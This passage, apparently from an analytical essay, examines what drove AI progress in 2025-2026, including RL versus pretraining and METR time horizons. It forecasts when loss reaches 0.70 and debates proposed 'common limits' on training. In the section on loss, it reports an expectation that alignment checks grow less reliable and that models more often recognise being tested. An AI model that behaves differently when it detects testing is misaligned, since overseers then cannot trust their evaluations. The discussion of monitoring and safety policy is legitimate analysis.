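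Timing is a further difficulty, because researchers need months to learn to use a new model well, and the results then have to go through a training run. dprkay therefore points out that a steady acceleration since late 2025 makes sense only if Claude Opus 4.5, not Mythos, set it off. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice that rate only recently. Hiring may account for some of the speedup, since two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor.

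### One change of pace at each company

Large-scale RL could also explain Anthropic's speed-up, because it had already changed the pace of progress once. Epoch AI tested this in April 2026 on four measures: its own index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks). For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the older results and checked how well they predicted the newer ones.

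On the first three measures, two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, predicted progress best. Reasoning models started higher and improved faster. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not aimed their RL at tasks of that kind. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

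The measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and RL works best. This fits the idea that RL caused the acceleration, and is also a reason not to assume the same speed-up in other kinds of work. *METR Time Horizons* reports that one of these measures, the time horizon, doubled about every three and a half months for models released since 2024, or grew roughly tenfold a year. METR had earlier estimated a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year.

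nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has continued into late 2026, separates the companies. The 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. It took OpenAI to the front, so its line became the industry's line. Anthropic's scores show no break in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, when the slope roughly doubled. Each company thus sped up once. The frontier did not double its pace twice, as it would have if a new cause had been added to the old one.

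nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break shouldn't simply be the effect of large-scale RL, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's break in 2024, because coding agents were still too weak. METR's own view that non-AI factors mattered more in late 2025 leaves room for this.

But Anthropic had released a reasoning model in February 2025, so the explanation holds only if the company didn't scale up RL until months later. No public figures for its RL compute confirm that. The argument is a good reason not to treat the late-2025 bend as proof that AI is speeding up research. It applies less to the rest of 2026, when Anthropic's agents were far more capable and METR had internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not.

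### If the boost from RL happens only once

These explanations lead to different forecasts. Vladimir Nesov argued in 2025 that time horizons were growing faster because RL compute was rapidly catching up with pretraining compute, which can happen only once. Nesov expected that if the boost ended soon, it would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

If the doubling time falls from seven months to three and a half, each month brings as much progress as two months did before. After ten months at that rate, progress is ten months ahead of the old trend. If the doubling time then returns to seven months, progress keeps that lead but continues at the old speed.

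The burst has lasted longer than Nesov expected. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) still put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Either RL had further to grow than Nesov thought, or something else kept progress fast. dprkay suspects that RL's share of training compute may now be too high to double again.

Renewed pretraining progress could have replaced RL as the main source of gains without changing how fast the indexes rose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that RL adds 10 index points a year while stalled pretraining adds only 2. If pretraining recovers and adds 8 just as RL drops to 4, the total stays at 12. A forecaster who saw only the index would miss this shift. The outlook would then depend on how long pretraining could keep up its new pace, and a backlog would not sustain that pace for long.

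Progress would be faster if pretraining and RL compounded, because a better base model would raise the return to RL. RL's contribution might then hold steady or grow even as its compute grew more slowly. The comparisons between OpenAI's models showed no sign of this in index points. But if five points still correspond to a doubling of time horizon (how long a task models can finish), a five-point gain from pretraining doubles whatever horizon RL has already achieved. A forecast in index points should therefore add the two contributions, while a forecast of time horizon should multiply them.

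AI's help with research could turn a one-time boost into a lasting one. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a loop in which more capable models do more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. Extra labour may not increase total effort much, because experiments also need compute. Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled without faster growth in compute, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour hardly helps without extra chips. The doubling doesn't rule out a limit at several times today's pace, and Davidson thinks the loop could still be too weak to keep progress accelerating.

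Growth in compute could also slow down. Nesov expected it to continue through the models of 2027, but had doubts about growth after that, because a 5-gigawatt data centre would cost about \$200 billion.

### When loss might reach 0.70

In the post that published OpenAI's losses, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects today's main methods of checking a model's alignment to get less reliable there, and models to recognise more often that someone is testing them. The date depends almost entirely on which trend continues. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 in November 2026, three rates give these results:

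| Yearly fall in loss | Loss of 0.70 | Loss of 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (METR's line since February 2026) | April 2027 | May 2027 |
| 0.067 (average from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra) | October 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 0.022 (METR's line before February 2026) | Mid-2029 | Mid-2030 |

The middle row is the most sensible guess if OpenAI was mostly catching up, because it averages the stalled period and the fast one. The last row looks too slow because it assumes the stall was normal. OpenAI's unreleased model is already at 0.732, and at the fastest rate its successors could reach 0.70 within about three months.

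It is easier to forecast when models will reach a given loss than what they will be able to do once they reach it, which even Pachocki can't say. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. These breakthroughs might lower the loss faster than any of the three rates, or let developers get more from a base model without lowering its loss.

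### The dispute over limits on loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on what he calls common limits. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal. Developers would commit not to go beyond a certain level, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone could be a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' chains of thought. Another limit and milestone would follow.

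Davidmanheim objects that loss per token isn't comparable between companies. Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token, so a common limit would stop Anthropic's models well before OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that they hadn't proposed a specific number and that adjusting for the difference was not hard. Measuring loss per byte of text would remove the effect of the tokenizer, although companies would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

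Kaplan shares the aim of pacing development but objects to basing a limit on loss, partly because loss barely reflects what RL adds. If developers couldn't lower their loss any further, they would have more reason to push RL, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods.

A limit on loss can stop a weaker model and allow a stronger one, as with GPT-4.5 and o3. How much such a limit would slow progress therefore depends on how pretraining and RL interact. If their gains compound, keeping the base model fixed also restricts how much RL can add, so the limit slows progress more than its wording suggests. If the gains are additive, RL still adds as much as before. If they partly substitute for each other, RL adds more to the weaker base that the limit preserves than it would to a stronger one, so developers lose less by stopping there.

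Kaplan's other concern resembles what gw thinks happened at OpenAI between 2024 and 2026. In gw's account, pretraining stalled for technical reasons, the company got its progress from RL, and research built up until one run could use it all. A deliberate limit might produce the same pattern, with loss staying flat for a long time and then falling suddenly when developers meet the milestone. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, raises the same problem and prefers limits on compute. But better methods could also accumulate under a compute limit, and most of the 2026 Claude models show how much a developer can achieve with less than 1e26 FLOP.

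Adding a limit on capability scores would cover RL, and Pachocki's wording is compatible with that. But the limit would apply later in the process, because a developer can measure a base model's loss before RL begins but can't get a benchmark score that reflects RL until much of that training is done.
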